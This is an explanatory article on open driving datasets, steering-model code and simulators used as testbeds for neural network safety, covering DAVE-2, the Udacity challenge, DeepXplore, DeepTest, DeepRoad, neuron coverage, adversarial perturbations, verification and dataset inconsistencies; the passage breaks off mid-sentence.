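# Open driving datasets, steering-model code and simulators as testbeds for neural network safety

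## Open driving data, steering code and simulators, and what a test on them measures

Open driving testbeds are publicly available road recordings, driving programs and simulators that researchers use to study the neural networks that control vehicles. A testbed can be a set of dashboard videos, a trained network with its code, or a simulated town, as long as different groups can run their methods on it and compare results. Much of the published work on how driving networks fail uses such material because test cars are expensive and crashes in them are dangerous. The value of this work for safety depends on how well a failure, or the absence of one, on recorded or simulated roads predicts what a physical vehicle does.

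Engineers build driving systems in two main ways. A modular system uses one part to find the lane and other cars (perception), another to choose a path (planning), and a third to turn the wheel (control). An end-to-end system replaces some or all of these parts with a learned network that maps sensor input directly to a planned path or driving commands. The simplest end-to-end system is a steering model, which takes camera images and outputs a steering angle. Early testing research used steering models more than any other kind of network.

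### How a steering model learns from a human driver

Neural networks were steering vehicles before modern deep learning. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN, a network very small by present standards, which steered a vehicle on public roads. A later project called DAVE, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, drove a radio-controlled car through an alley full of junk, but it crashed about every 20 metres in complex surroundings. The chip company NVIDIA then built DAVE-2 for full-size cars. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes DAVE-2 in enough detail for others to copy it.

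The team fixed three cameras behind the windscreen of a car and recorded video while a person drove, logging the driver's steering from the car's internal data network. They stored each steering command as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. On a straight road r is infinite and 1/r is zero. Left turns are negative and right turns positive, so a right turn with a 50-metre radius is stored as 0.02. Using 1/r also made the system independent of any one car's geometry. By late March 2016 the team had collected about 72 hours of driving. They kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, sampled ten frames a second, and included extra frames from curves so that the network would not become biased towards driving straight.

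Training then consists of repeated small corrections. The network receives an image and computes a command; the training software compares that command with the human's and adjusts the network's weights to bring the two closer. The quantity it minimises is the mean squared error, where $c_i$ is the recorded command for image $i$, $\hat{c}_i$ the network's command, and $n$ the number of images:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-\hat{c}_i)^2$$

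DAVE-2 had nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable parameters. Its early layers learned to respond to the outline of the road, although nobody had labeled lane markings or road edges in its training data.

A good driver rarely strays, so recordings of good driving contain almost no examples of how to recover when the car is off course. Bojarski and colleagues warned that a car steered by a network trained only on such recordings would slowly drift off the road, so they added views from off-course positions. The left and right cameras supplied two shifted views, and software warped the images to imitate further shifts and rotations. For each altered image, the team replaced the human driver's command with one that would return the car to its proper position and direction within two seconds. The warping treated everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorted cars, poles and trees,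 but the team judged that this did little harm to training.

Before any road test the network drove through recorded video. The simulator presented a frame, took the network's command, computed where the car would have gone, and warped the next frame to match that position. Whenever the virtual car was more than one metre from the lane centre, the program counted an intervention and put the car back. The score charged six seconds for each intervention:

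$$\text{autonomy} = \left(1-\frac{6 \times \text{interventions}}{\text{elapsed seconds}}\right)\times 100$$

Counting six seconds for each intervention, ten interventions in 600 seconds give a score of 90%. On real roads the team measured the share of time that the car steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns from one road onto another. The share was about 98% on a typical drive in Monmouth County, New Jersey, and the car also drove ten miles of motorway without any intervention. If each takeover on the local roads also lasted six seconds, 98% means about twelve takeovers an hour. The paper's text gives no replay score to compare with the road figure, so readers cannot tell from it how well the replay predicted the drive.

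The effect of a steering command also depends on the vehicle that carries it out. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a later account of the same line of work, describes a trial on a Husky, a wheeled robot that turns by running its left and right wheels at different speeds. The team had to determine by experiment which wheel speeds corresponded to the network's commands.

### The Udacity challenge and its simulator

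NVIDIA described a method, while the online education company Udacity gave researchers a downloadable package. Udacity launched a course for self-driving-car engineers in September 2016 and decided to build an open-source car alongside it, with code from its students. According to Udacity's *Self-Driving Car* repository, ordinary open-source practices did not suit a two-ton vehicle, so the company split the problem into prize challenges. These would let it benchmark the safety of code before running it in the car.

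Udacity released the recordings in parts that autumn. The first covered less than 13 minutes of driving on a sunny day in late September, and the second covered just under an hour in cloudy weather. Udacity and Auro Robotics then published three hours of daytime driving in city and highway traffic, recorded with three cameras. On 20 October a car drove from Udacity's office to San Francisco along El Camino Real and back, which took nearly three and a half hours. Udacity announced that the test recordings for the steering challenge would come from the same route and would contain only the centre camera's view. The repository eventually held more than ten hours of driving data, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it.

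In Challenge 2, the steering contest, teams received video with the human driver's steering angle attached to each frame. The winner was the team whose network came closest to the human's angles on video it had not trained on. The part of the data that later research used most is small. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) count 33,808 training images and 5,614 test images at 20 frames a second, or about 28 minutes of driving for training and less than five minutes for testing. All of the test video was recorded in sunshine.

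Five of the entries became standard subjects for testing research:

- Komanda won. Its network treats time as an extra dimension of the image, so that it can pick up motion, and passes the result to a recurrent layer, which carries information forward from earlier frames. It also predicts the car's speed and the torque on the steering wheel.
- Rambo came second. It works on the differences between consecutive greyscale frames and merges the outputs of three convolutional networks, two of them modelled on NVIDIA's.
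- Chauffeur came third. One network extracts features from each image, and a recurrent network predicts the angle from the features of the last 100 images.
- Epoch, a single convolutional network, came sixth. Its team did not publish the trained weights, so Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built the testing tool DeepTest, had to train it again from the team's instructions.
- Autumn computes optical flow, the apparent movement of each part of the picture between frames, and feeds that to a convolutional network. It has no score on the final leaderboard.

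The contest ranked teams by root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and human steering angles. Oinar and Kim (2022), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction*, give Komanda's score on the hidden part of the test as 0.0512 and Rambo's as 0.056. Tian and colleagues read a value of 1 as 25 degrees, which would make Komanda's error about 1.3 degrees. Ul Haq and colleagues adopted that reading but could find no explicit statement of the unit.

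Oinar and Kim also trained a DAVE-2 network on the Udacity data and got 0.1327, more than twice Komanda's error. Their own design, which combined ordinary images with optical flow, reached 0.0577 and so did not beat the 2016 winner. They suggest that networks working from a single image do badly because one picture does not reveal the car's speed. The comparison says little about which network would drive better. Every picture in the contest's test came from a position that a human driver had steered to, so the score never rewarded the ability to recover, which NVIDIA had gone to such trouble to teach. (Oinar and Kim write that the Udacity data were NVIDIA's own recordings. Udacity's notes on its drives from its own office contradict this.)

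In February 2017, Udacity also released the source code for the driving simulator its students used in their coursework, as Campus Technology's *Udacity Releases Self-Driving Car Simulator Source Code* reported. A student steers a car around a track by hand while the program saves images and steering angles. The student then trains a network on this data and lets it drive the same track. Anyone can build new tracks from ready-made pieces of road in Unity, the game engine the simulator runs on. Researchers could now see how a steering model's mistakes affected the car's path, which they could not do with recordings alone.

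Udacity no longer maintains its main repository or its simulator. It marks the repository as deprecated, and the record for *A self-driving car simulator built with Unity* shows an archived project last changed in February 2022. An automated scan by RepoPilot in May 2026 found no later changes.

### Other shared datasets, simulators and driving software

Three larger datasets are mainly for the perception part of a driving system, and their labels mark objects on and around the road. KITTI, from 2012, contains camera, laser-scanner and position data from drives in and around Karlsruhe, Germany. nuScenes comes from the self-driving company nuTonomy and was labeled on the platform of Scale, an annotation company, according to SiliconANGLE. The Waymo Open Dataset began in 2019 with 1,000 20-second segments, which Waymo (2019) recorded in and around Phoenix, Kirkland, Mountain View and San Francisco,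 by day and night and in sun and rain.

CARLA is an open-source simulator with towns, traffic and weather that a researcher can set. LGSVL was a similar open-source simulator, but it is no longer supported. BeamNG grew out of a driving game and models in detail how a vehicle's body moves and deforms. All three run scenarios, which specify the road, the weather, and the other road users and their movements. Car makers also use commercial simulators such as PreScan, in which Ul Haq and colleagues ran their tests.

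Some testbeds are complete driving programs. Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, and Autoware, a community project, are modular systems for automated vehicles, while openpilot, from the company comma.ai, is driver-assistance software that owners install in ordinary cars. Donkey Car is a small physical car with a camera and an on-board computer, cheap enough that a laboratory can risk crashing it. Tests on it involve real motors and real light, but Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) caution in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies, that testing on a small physical vehicle does not by itself show that a result holds for a full-size one.

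### Offline and closed-loop tests

An offline test scores a network on a fixed set of images or recordings. The researcher shows it each picture, notes the predicted angle and compares it with the human's. Whatever the network answers, the next picture stays the same. The usual score is the mean absolute error,

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\theta_i-\hat{\theta}_i\right|$$

where $\theta_i$ is the human driver's angle for image $i$ and $\hat{\theta}_i$ the network's. If a network misses by 1, 0 and 2 degrees on three images, its mean absolute error is 1 degree. Ul Haq and colleagues prefer this measure to the root mean square error because it reads directly as a steering angle. Both measures treat the human's angle as the right answer, which it only roughly is. In the Udacity test recording the driver's hands wander by up to about 3 degrees on straight road, and a network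 that held the wheel still would collect an error for it.

In a closed-loop test the network's output moves the vehicle and so changes the next image. One step in a simulator goes like this:

1. The simulator renders image $i_j$ from the car's present position.
2. The network predicts a steering angle $\hat{\theta}_j$ from it.
3. A model of the vehicle's motion applies that angle for a fraction of a second and computes the car's new position and direction.
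4. The simulator renders image $i_{j+1}$ from there, and the cycle starts again.

In a closed loop, the order and sign of steering errors matter, but mean absolute error discards both. Two networks whose front-wheel angle is wrong by half a degree in every frame have the same mean absolute error, yet they can take a car to different places. On a straight road at 50 kilometres an hour, in a car with 2.7 metres between its axles, a network that always errs to the right and never corrects itself puts the car 1.5 metres off its line after about 30 metres, or a little over two seconds. If the network instead errs right and left in alternate frames, at twenty frames a second, the car strays by a few centimetres over the same distance.

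A real network may correct the drift by steering back as the picture changes, and a closed-loop test allows this. So a poor offline score need not mean poor driving either. Codevilla (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that some networks with very low prediction error drove catastrophically, while others with relatively high error drove well.

### Verdicts, false alarms and missed faults

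A test needs a rule for deciding whether a run passes or fails, which software engineers call a test oracle. For lane keeping, the rule is usually a limit on the car's distance from the lane centre. Ul Haq and colleagues count a run as a safety violation if the car gets 1.5 metres or more from the centre at any point. The limit in NVIDIA's replay was one metre, so a car that drifts 1.2 metres from the centre fails by NVIDIA's rule but passes by the 1.5-metre rule.

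Offline tests also need a rule for what counts as an error, and theirs is harder to justify because a car can safely take the same bend with many slightly different steering angles. Tian and colleagues note that a rule allowing almost no deviation flags many harmless errors, while a looser rule misses real ones.

Suppose now that the rule is 1.5 metres and that a laboratory runs the same steering model in a simulator and in a physical car, on matching bends. On the first bend, the simulated car leaves its lane because the edge of the road is drawn in a flat grey that the network confuses with the verge. The physical car takes the bend without trouble, so the simulated failure is a false alarm, and engineers may spend weeks repairing a fault that exists only in the graphics. On the second bend, the simulated car stays within half a metre of the centre, but the physical car's steering responds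 a little late, and it runs wide and crosses the line. This is a missed fault, and Lambertenghi and colleagues call its effect false confidence. A missed fault is worse for safety than a false alarm because engineers are less likely to look for a fault after a clean result.

Both mistakes in this example come from the reality gap, the difference between a simulated or synthetic observation, motion or outcome and its real counterpart. The gap was in the image on the first bend and in the car's motion on the second. Recorded video has real images, so it avoids the image gap unless someone alters the pictures. But an offline test involves no motion, so it would have missed the late steering.

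### Why research groups share testbeds

The first reason to test in simulation is cost. Ul Haq and colleagues ran more than 700 test scenarios in about 350 hours of simulation. Most universities could not afford to stage that many on a closed track, with a safety driver and the right weather. Simulations can also run in parallel, and a team can repeat a whole set of tests after each change to the software.

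The other reason to use a simulator is to test situations that could end in a crash. Nobody can drive a real car at a pedestrian to see whether the network steers away, and ordinary recordings rarely contain a collision. A simulator can repeat the same near miss a thousand times, with the pedestrian a step further out each time.

Sharing models and test images makes results easier to compare, but doesn't guarantee that two groups will get the same score. When Ul Haq and colleagues ran the published Chauffeur and Komanda models on the Udacity test images, both had higher root mean square errors than on the leaderboard. Chauffeur's error was 0.092 instead of 0.058, and Komanda's was 0.058 instead of 0.048. They attributed the differences to the versions of Python and the software libraries, which Udacity had not fully recorded.

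Sharing also narrows what researchers study. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for public steering models to add to Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, but the others were either much less accurate or incompatible with their simulator. Researchers have therefore tried one testing method after another on the same few contest entries from 2016, and they can easily mistake a quirk of one entry for a property of steering models in general.

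## Tests that alter recorded road images

The Udacity recordings show the roads, light and weather of a few drives in the autumn of 2016. Researchers who want to test a steering model in fog or with a tilted camera can either drive again or alter the recorded pictures, which is far cheaper. But the altered pictures have no known correct steering angle, because the human driver was responding to the original scene. People labeling them by hand can hardly tell from a still picture, to within a degree or two, how far to turn the wheel.

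Software engineers already had two ways of testing a program whose correct output they did not know. In differential testing, they run several programs written for the same task on one input and look for disagreement. In metamorphic testing, they run one program on an input and an altered copy, then check whether the two outputs are related as they should be. The expected relationship is called a metamorphic relation. For example, a tester who does not know the sine of 0.7 still knows that the sine of −0.7 must be the same number with the opposite sign. For a steering model, the relation might be that adding rain to an image should leave the steering angle about the same.

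### Networks that check each other

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) applied differential testing to three steering networks, all variants of NVIDIA's DAVE-2. The first copied the published design, the second had its starting weights set differently, and the third had fewer layers and 844 neurons instead of 1,560. The team trained them on 101,396 Udacity images, about three times the usual count, which suggests they used all three cameras. Each network had a mean squared error below 0.001 on ordinary test images.

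DeepXplore, their program, then searches for pictures that split the networks:

1. It takes a recorded image on which all the networks agree.
2. It picks one network at random to be the dissenter.
3. It computes how a small change to each pixel would affect every network's output, and changes the image so as to push the dissenter away from the agreed answer while the others keep to it.
4. It repeats the third step until the networks disagree, and saves that image as a test.

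The paper sets out the search for classifiers, networks that sort images into classes. Let $F_k(x)_c$ be network $k$'s confidence that image $x$ belongs to class $c$, the class on which all of them first agreed, and let $j$ be the dissenter. The program changes $x$ to increase

$$\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)_c-\lambda_1F_j(x)_c+\lambda_2f_n(x)$$

The last term, $f_n(x)$, is the output of a neuron that no earlier test has activated, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the aims. For steering, the paper's examples of disagreement are images that make one network steer left and another right. The paper doesn't state how many degrees apart two outputs must be to count as a disagreement.

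In the runs that produced the driving counts, the program could only lighten or darken every pixel in an image by the same amount. From 2,000 random test images per network, it found 1,720 disagreements for the copy of NVIDIA's design, 1,866 for the second variant and 1,930 for the smallest. So for 86 to 97% of ordinary road images, the networks disagreed at some brightness level. The paper describes no limit on how dark an image may become, other than the range of pixel values. In one of its examples, a network correctly steers left, but on a slightly darker copy of the image it steers right, towards a guardrail. Pei and colleagues call this a crash, although the test involved no moving car, real or simulated.

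When the networks disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If all the networks make the same mistake, the program finds nothing. Pei and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter, because developers mostly build their networks independently. But their own three steering networks shared a design and a training set, so they probably made some of the same mistakes. They also caution that the number of disagreements is a poor measure of a test's quality, because tiny changes to one picture that causes a disagreement can produce many more disagreements with the same cause.

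### DeepTest and its tolerance

DeepTest, a tool by Tian and colleagues, needs only one network at a time. It makes nine kinds of change to a recorded image: brightness, contrast, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation, blur, rain and fog, the last two made with Photoshop filters. Tian and colleagues ran it on Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch.

The strictest metamorphic relation would demand exactly the same angle before and after the change. Tian and colleagues instead tied the tolerance to the network's ordinary error:

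$$(\theta_i-\hat{\theta}_i^{\,t})^2\le\lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the human driver's steering angle for the original picture, $\hat{\theta}_i^{\,t}$ is the network's angle for the altered copy, and $\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's mean squared error on unaltered pictures. The tester chooses $\lambda$, and a larger value allows a larger difference between the two angles.

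For example, the paper lists Chauffeur's mean squared error as 0.06, with steering angles scaled so that 1 means 25 degrees. With $\lambda=5$, the limit is 0.30. If the human steered 2.5 degrees to the left (0.10) and Chauffeur steers 12.5 degrees to the right (−0.50) on the rainy copy, the squared difference is 0.36, so DeepTest reports an error. If Chauffeur steers only 7.5 degrees to the right (−0.30), the squared difference is 0.16 and DeepTest reports no error, even though the network is 10 degrees away from the human and turning the other way.

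The real tolerance may have been much tighter. Chauffeur's leaderboard score of 0.058 was a root mean square error, so the 0.06 in the paper looks like a root mean square error that wasn't labelled as one. Squaring it gives 0.0036 and a limit of 0.018, so any angle more than 3.4 degrees from the human's would count as an error, compared with 13.7 degrees under the first reading. A reader cannot judge how serious the reported errors are without knowing which figure the program used.

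The relation is also odd in that it compares the network's steering angle on the altered image with the human's angle and ignores the network's angle on the original. A network that already steered very differently from the human can fail the rain test even if the rain didn't change its steering. Errors in Udacity's labels also affect the number of failures for this reason.

Some alterations, such as rotating an image by 30 degrees, change the correct steering angle. Tian and colleagues therefore dropped any setting of a simple alteration if the network's average squared error on the altered images differed from its error on the originals by more than 0.03. This filter removes unfair tests, but it also removes the settings that harmed the network's performance most, because a large difference in average error can come from either an unfair test or a real weakness. They did not apply the filter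 to rain, fog or combined alterations.

With $\lambda=5$, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors. (The paper's running text swaps the totals for rain and fog. The counts below come from its tables.)

| Alteration | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 |
| Combinations found by search | 89 | 65 | 666 |
| Single simple alterations | 152 | 129 | 49 |

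One network's errors under one fog filter make up almost two thirds of the total. The counts also depend heavily on the tolerance, $\lambda$. When Tian and colleagues raised it from 1 to 10, the rain errors fell from 6,133 to 63 and the fog errors from 9,018 to 2,801.

They also retrained Epoch with two thirds of the rainy and foggy pictures and tested it on the rest. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the team divided the frames at random, and in video at 20 frames a second nearly every test frame has a nearly identical one in the training set. The test pictures also went through the same filters as the training pictures, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle other fog.

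### Weather from an image translator

DeepTest simulates rain by drawing lines over a sunny photograph. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected in *DeepRoad* that real rain wets the camera and blurs the view, and that no simple filter can imitate the different ways snow changes a road and a tree. They argued that when a network errs on an unrealistic image, nobody can tell whether the network or the test is at fault.

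They used an existing image translator called UNIT. It has one encoder for dry scenes and another for snowy ones, and both compress a picture into a shared code that should hold the layout of the scene. Two generators turn the code back into a picture, one dry and the other snowy. During training, two other networks, called discriminators, learn to tell generated pictures from real ones, while the generators learn to make pictures that the discriminators classify as real. This arrangement is called a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A picture translated from dry to snowy and back must also match the original. To add snow to a frame, the program encodes it as a dry scene and decodes it as a snowy one. Training doesn't require photographs of the same place in both kinds of weather.

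The team trained the translator on Udacity video for the dry scenes and on a single YouTube video for each kind of weather (29 minutes of driving in heavy snow and 69 minutes in hard rain). They took 1,000 frames from each and discarded those in which wipers crossed the windscreen. They then translated two Udacity episodes, 20,826 frames in all, and ran three public models, Autumn, Chauffeur and Rwightman, on both versions. They counted a frame as an inconsistency if a network's steering angle on the translated picture differed from its angle on the original by more than a set bound.

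| Network and weather | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, snow | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Chauffeur, snow | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Rwightman, snow | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Autumn, rain | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur, rain | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rwightman, rain | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Chauffeur's and Rwightman's counts shrink as the bound widens, as one would expect if weather disturbs a network more in some frames than in others. Autumn's count in rain doesn't change, so its prediction moved by more than 40 degrees in all 5,279 of those frames. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn is affected this way because it has no memory of earlier frames. Its reliance on optical flow is at least as likely a cause, since a translator that redraws each frame separately can make textures flicker, which creates apparent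 motion that wasn't in the original footage.

Rwightman was the most consistent of the three networks, although it had ranked below the other two in Udacity's contest. This kind of consistency does not prove that a network steers well, because a network that gave the same angle for every image would be perfectly consistent but could not follow a winding road.

By 2025 diffusion models did most of the image editing that GANs had done in 2018. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into a picture in many small steps. To put snow on a road, a program adds some noise to the recorded frame and then removes it while guiding the result towards a written description, such as "heavy snow". The tester no longer has to find video of each kind of weather and train a translator on it. The metamorphic relation stays the same, but a diffusion model can leave out a lane line or redraw a kerb in a picture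 that looks convincing. Adding less noise keeps more of the original layout but limits how far the weather can change. Testers can screen the results with a segmentation network, which labels every pixel as road, car, sky and so on, and reject pictures in which the road has moved.

### Whether the altered picture still shows the same road

An altered image is a fair test if a car's camera could have taken it and the original steering angle is still correct. Shifting an image sideways can break the second condition. NVIDIA's DAVE-2 was trained to steer back when it saw a shifted view, but DeepTest shifts images by 10 to 100 pixels and expects the angle to stay close to the original. A network trained the same way as DAVE-2 could therefore fail the test because it steers back as intended.

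Tian and colleagues looked through the 6,339 errors they had reported and judged that the network's steering was safe in 130, or 2%. The share was 8% for single simple alterations, 6% for combinations, 3% for rain and under 1% for fog. This fits the worry about geometry, because the simple alterations and the combinations include shifts and rotations, while rain and fog leave the road where it was. The tool's developers made these judgments themselves and called the inspection subjective. They also judged still pictures, so the 2% does not estimate how many errors would disappear on a physical car.

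Zhang and colleagues give less evidence on this point. They show translated frames next to frames from the YouTube videos and find them similar, but they don't report how many translations failed. If the translator covered a lane line with snow, a sensible driver might also choose a different path, but the test would still count the model's change of path as an inconsistency.

### Neuron coverage and its critics

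DeepXplore and DeepTest also needed a way to decide when they had tested enough. Engineers who test ordinary software measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests have run, since a line that never ran may hide a fault. Code coverage is useless for a neural network because a single picture runs every line. What the network has learned is in its weights. Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead. For a set of test images $T$, a network with neurons $N$ and a threshold $t$, neuron coverage is

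$$\mathrm{NC}(T)=\frac{\left|\{n\in N:\ \text{out}(n,x)>t\ \text{for at least one } x\in T\}\right|}{|N|}$$

(The formula printed in their paper requires the neuron to exceed the threshold for all the images. Their text and experiments use at least one.)

Suppose that a network has five neurons, with these outputs for two images:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
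| Image A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Image B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, image A activates neurons 1 and 4, so coverage is 40%. Image B also activates neuron 2, which raises coverage to 60%. A tester would then look for an image that activates neuron 3 or 5. With DeepTest's threshold of 0.2, the same two images cover 80%.

There was some evidence that neuron coverage reflects how varied a set of tests is. Running Pei and colleagues' driving networks on ten random road pictures executed all of their code but activated under 4% of their neurons at a threshold of 0.75. In a network that reads handwritten digits, two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for images of two different digits. A set of tests with higher coverage should therefore contain more varied situations and expose more faults.

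DeepTest's own results already made the first half of that argument look doubtful for steering. Coverage rose and fell with the steering angle in Epoch (rank correlation 0.78). For Chauffeur and Rambo, the correlations were −0.10 and −0.11, statistically significant but too weak to be useful. *NPC* (2022), which proposes a measure based on paths through the network, cites evidence that existing coverage measures do not rise with the variety of outputs.

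High coverage is also easy to reach in some networks. In one of Rambo's three sub-networks, 100 ordinary pictures were enough to activate 97% of the neurons, so coverage could hardly guide the search any further. Rambo still produced most of the errors DeepTest found. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) describes earlier work in which tests with full coverage were easy to find for networks that could still be fooled by trivial adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly to make a network err.

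Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues ran the most direct experiment in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They took an established method for making adversarial examples and added a term that rewarded higher coverage. The resulting tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the network towards a narrower set of answers. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues retrained networks on tests from a coverage-driven tool and found that higher coverage did not produce better networks. A replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), also found that methods that follow the network's gradients uncovered more defects than methods that pursue coverage.

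*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes the many errors that early tools found to their search for harmful changes, rather than to the coverage they also pursued. DeepXplore fits this account, because two of the three terms in its formula directly reward disagreement. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) reviews studies that support the same explanation. In them, coverage rose with the number of errors when the tests included adversarial images, but had no significant relation to errors on natural images. A car's camera records mostly natural images, so high coverage is not a good reason to trust a steering model.

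### Small changes aimed at the steering angle

Adversarial examples are also a security problem. In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019) assume an attacker who has taken over one of the car's control units, knows everything about the steering model, and can alter camera images before they reach it. They trained two networks on the Udacity data, one based on Epoch and one on NVIDIA's design.

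In the first experiment, the networks chose only between left, straight and right. The attack could make them choose either wrong direction for any of 300 test pictures. The team measured the change to a picture as the square root of the summed squared differences over all pixel values, with each value between 0 and 1. A change of 0.82 was enough for every attack on the Epoch network. Spread evenly over a colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels, that is about one step per value on the usual 256-step brightness scale, which nobody would notice. The NVIDIA-type network required changes of up to 121. If the units are the same, that is more than half the full brightness range per value.

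The second experiment attacked the steering angle itself, on 100 pictures and with the Epoch network only. The squared error grew 2.4 times for the median picture, more than twentyfold for a tenth of the pictures, and 69-fold in the worst case. But the errors were tiny before the attack, and the largest squared error under attack was 0.014, which corresponds to about three degrees. (One illustration lists a larger error, of 0.05.) In the example the team shows, the prediction moves from 4.25 degrees to 2.25 degrees on the same side. A test on single images cannot show whether two or three degrees would take a car out of its lane.

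In the direction experiment, each altered picture took about 5 seconds to compute for the Epoch network and 25 for the other. Udacity's camera recorded 20 pictures a second, so the attack as described was too slow to alter pictures as a moving car records them. Faster hardware or a change prepared in advance might solve this, but Chernikova and colleagues did not test either.

### Proofs about all nearby images

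When an attack fails, a better attack may still succeed. Formal verification tries to settle the matter with a mathematical proof. For a steering model $f$ and a recorded image $x$, the usual claim is

$$|f(x')-f(x)|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \max_p|x'_p-x_p|\le\varepsilon$$

If no pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the steering angle changes by at most $\delta$. This claim covers far more images than anyone could test one by one.

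A simple way to prove such a claim is to pass ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose an image has two pixels, $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=0.4$, and each can vary by up to 0.01 in either direction. The network has two neurons, $h_1=\max(0,\,2x_1-x_2)$ and $h_2=\max(0,\,x_1)$, and its steering angle in degrees is $10h_1-20h_2$. For the original image the angle is −4 degrees. Over all permitted changes, $h_1$ lies between 0.57 and 0.63, and $h_2$ between 0.49 and 0.51. The angle therefore lies between $5.7-10.2=-4.5$ and $6.3-9.8=-3.5$ degrees, which proves that no permitted change moves the angle by more than half a degree.

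The true range is narrower because both neurons depend on $x_1$, which cancels out when their formulas are combined. This leaves $-10x_2$, which varies only between −4.1 and −3.9. The range method does not track this shared dependence, so it could not have proved a limit of 0.2 degrees even though that limit holds. In a network with many layers, the overestimates accumulate until the bound is useless. Exact methods avoid them by treating each neuron's "on" and "off" states as separate cases, but every neuron that could be in either state may double the number of cases. Pei and colleagues wrote in 2017 that verification did not scale to networks of practical size. Later tools combine tighter bounds with selective case splitting and can handle much larger networks.

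Even a perfect proof of this kind covers only the neighbourhood of one recorded image, and each new image needs its own proof. Rain, snow or a low sun changes many pixels by far more than a small $\varepsilon$, so most of the pictures from DeepTest and DeepRoad lie outside the proven set. A verifier can instead cover a specific alteration, such as brightening the whole frame by any amount up to a fifth, because a single number describes that change. Snow is harder to cover this way because no short formula describes every way it can lie on a road.

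The proof also takes the network's original answer as its reference. If a steering model turns towards the verge on the recorded frame, a verifier can prove that it will do the same on every nearby frame. The proof does not cover the vehicle's motion either, so the permitted errors might still add up and carry a car out of its lane.

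## Audits of the shared datasets and code

DeepTest, DeepRoad and the attacks on steering angles all use the recorded video, its labels and the published networks as given. Few researchers have set out to inspect this material. Much of the evidence about its faults comes from papers on other subjects, whose descriptions of the same files conflict.

### How much driving the Udacity steering set contains

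Ul Haq and colleagues describe the steering set as two videos, one with the 33,808 training images and one with the 5,614 test images. At 20 frames a second, the test video lasts 281 seconds.

The training images come from five drives, however. Du, Guo and Simpson (2019), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*, list their lengths as 221, 791, 99, 212 and 371 seconds. At 20 frames a second, the total of 1,694 seconds would give 33,880 images, close to the actual 33,808. Valiente, Zaman and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Steering Angle for Cooperative Self-driving Vehicles*, also count five trips and the same total time. The breaks between drives matter for a network with a memory, such as Chauffeur. If someone feeds it the five drives as one video, it starts each new drive with up to five seconds of the previous one in its memory.

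Almost half of the training time comes from the 791-second drive, most of which is on a two-lane road over a summit. Du and colleagues note that some of its bends are so tight that the centre camera captures little of the road. The driver could look round these bends, so a network working from single images must predict the steering there without information the driver had.

Papers also disagree about the number of images. Chernikova and colleagues twice give the number of training images as 33,608 instead of 33,808, a difference of ten seconds of driving. They also date the contest to 2014, two years before it took place, so a misprint is more likely than a separate version of the data. Du and colleagues count 101,397 training images from all three cameras and 5,615 test images, while Pei and colleagues count 101,396 training images. The difference of one could come from counting the header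 line of the label file.

A much larger difference appears in *Learning to Steer by Mimicking Features from Heterogeneous Auxiliary Networks* (2018), which uses "Udacity" to mean 404,916 training images. This is the total of three recordings listed in *Deep Steering* (2017), which contain 223,988, 147,120 and 33,808 images. Both papers test on the usual 5,614 images. Two groups can therefore both report an error "on Udacity" even though one trained its network on 28 minutes of driving and the other on more than five and a half hours.

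*Deep Steering* uses what it calls a "bug-free subset" of the data and notes that Udacity was still updating the collection after the contest. It lists no speed, torque or position data for the test recording, so nobody can check Komanda's predictions of speed and torque on the standard test images.

### Why 5,614 images are not 5,614 independent tests

A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 70 centimetres between consecutive frames, so the frames are nearly identical. A network that mistakes a shadow for the edge of the road in one frame will usually make the same mistake in the next, and the second error adds almost no information.

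Statisticians express this as an effective sample size. If the errors in neighbouring frames have a correlation of $r$, and the correlation fades steadily with distance, then $n$ frames are worth about

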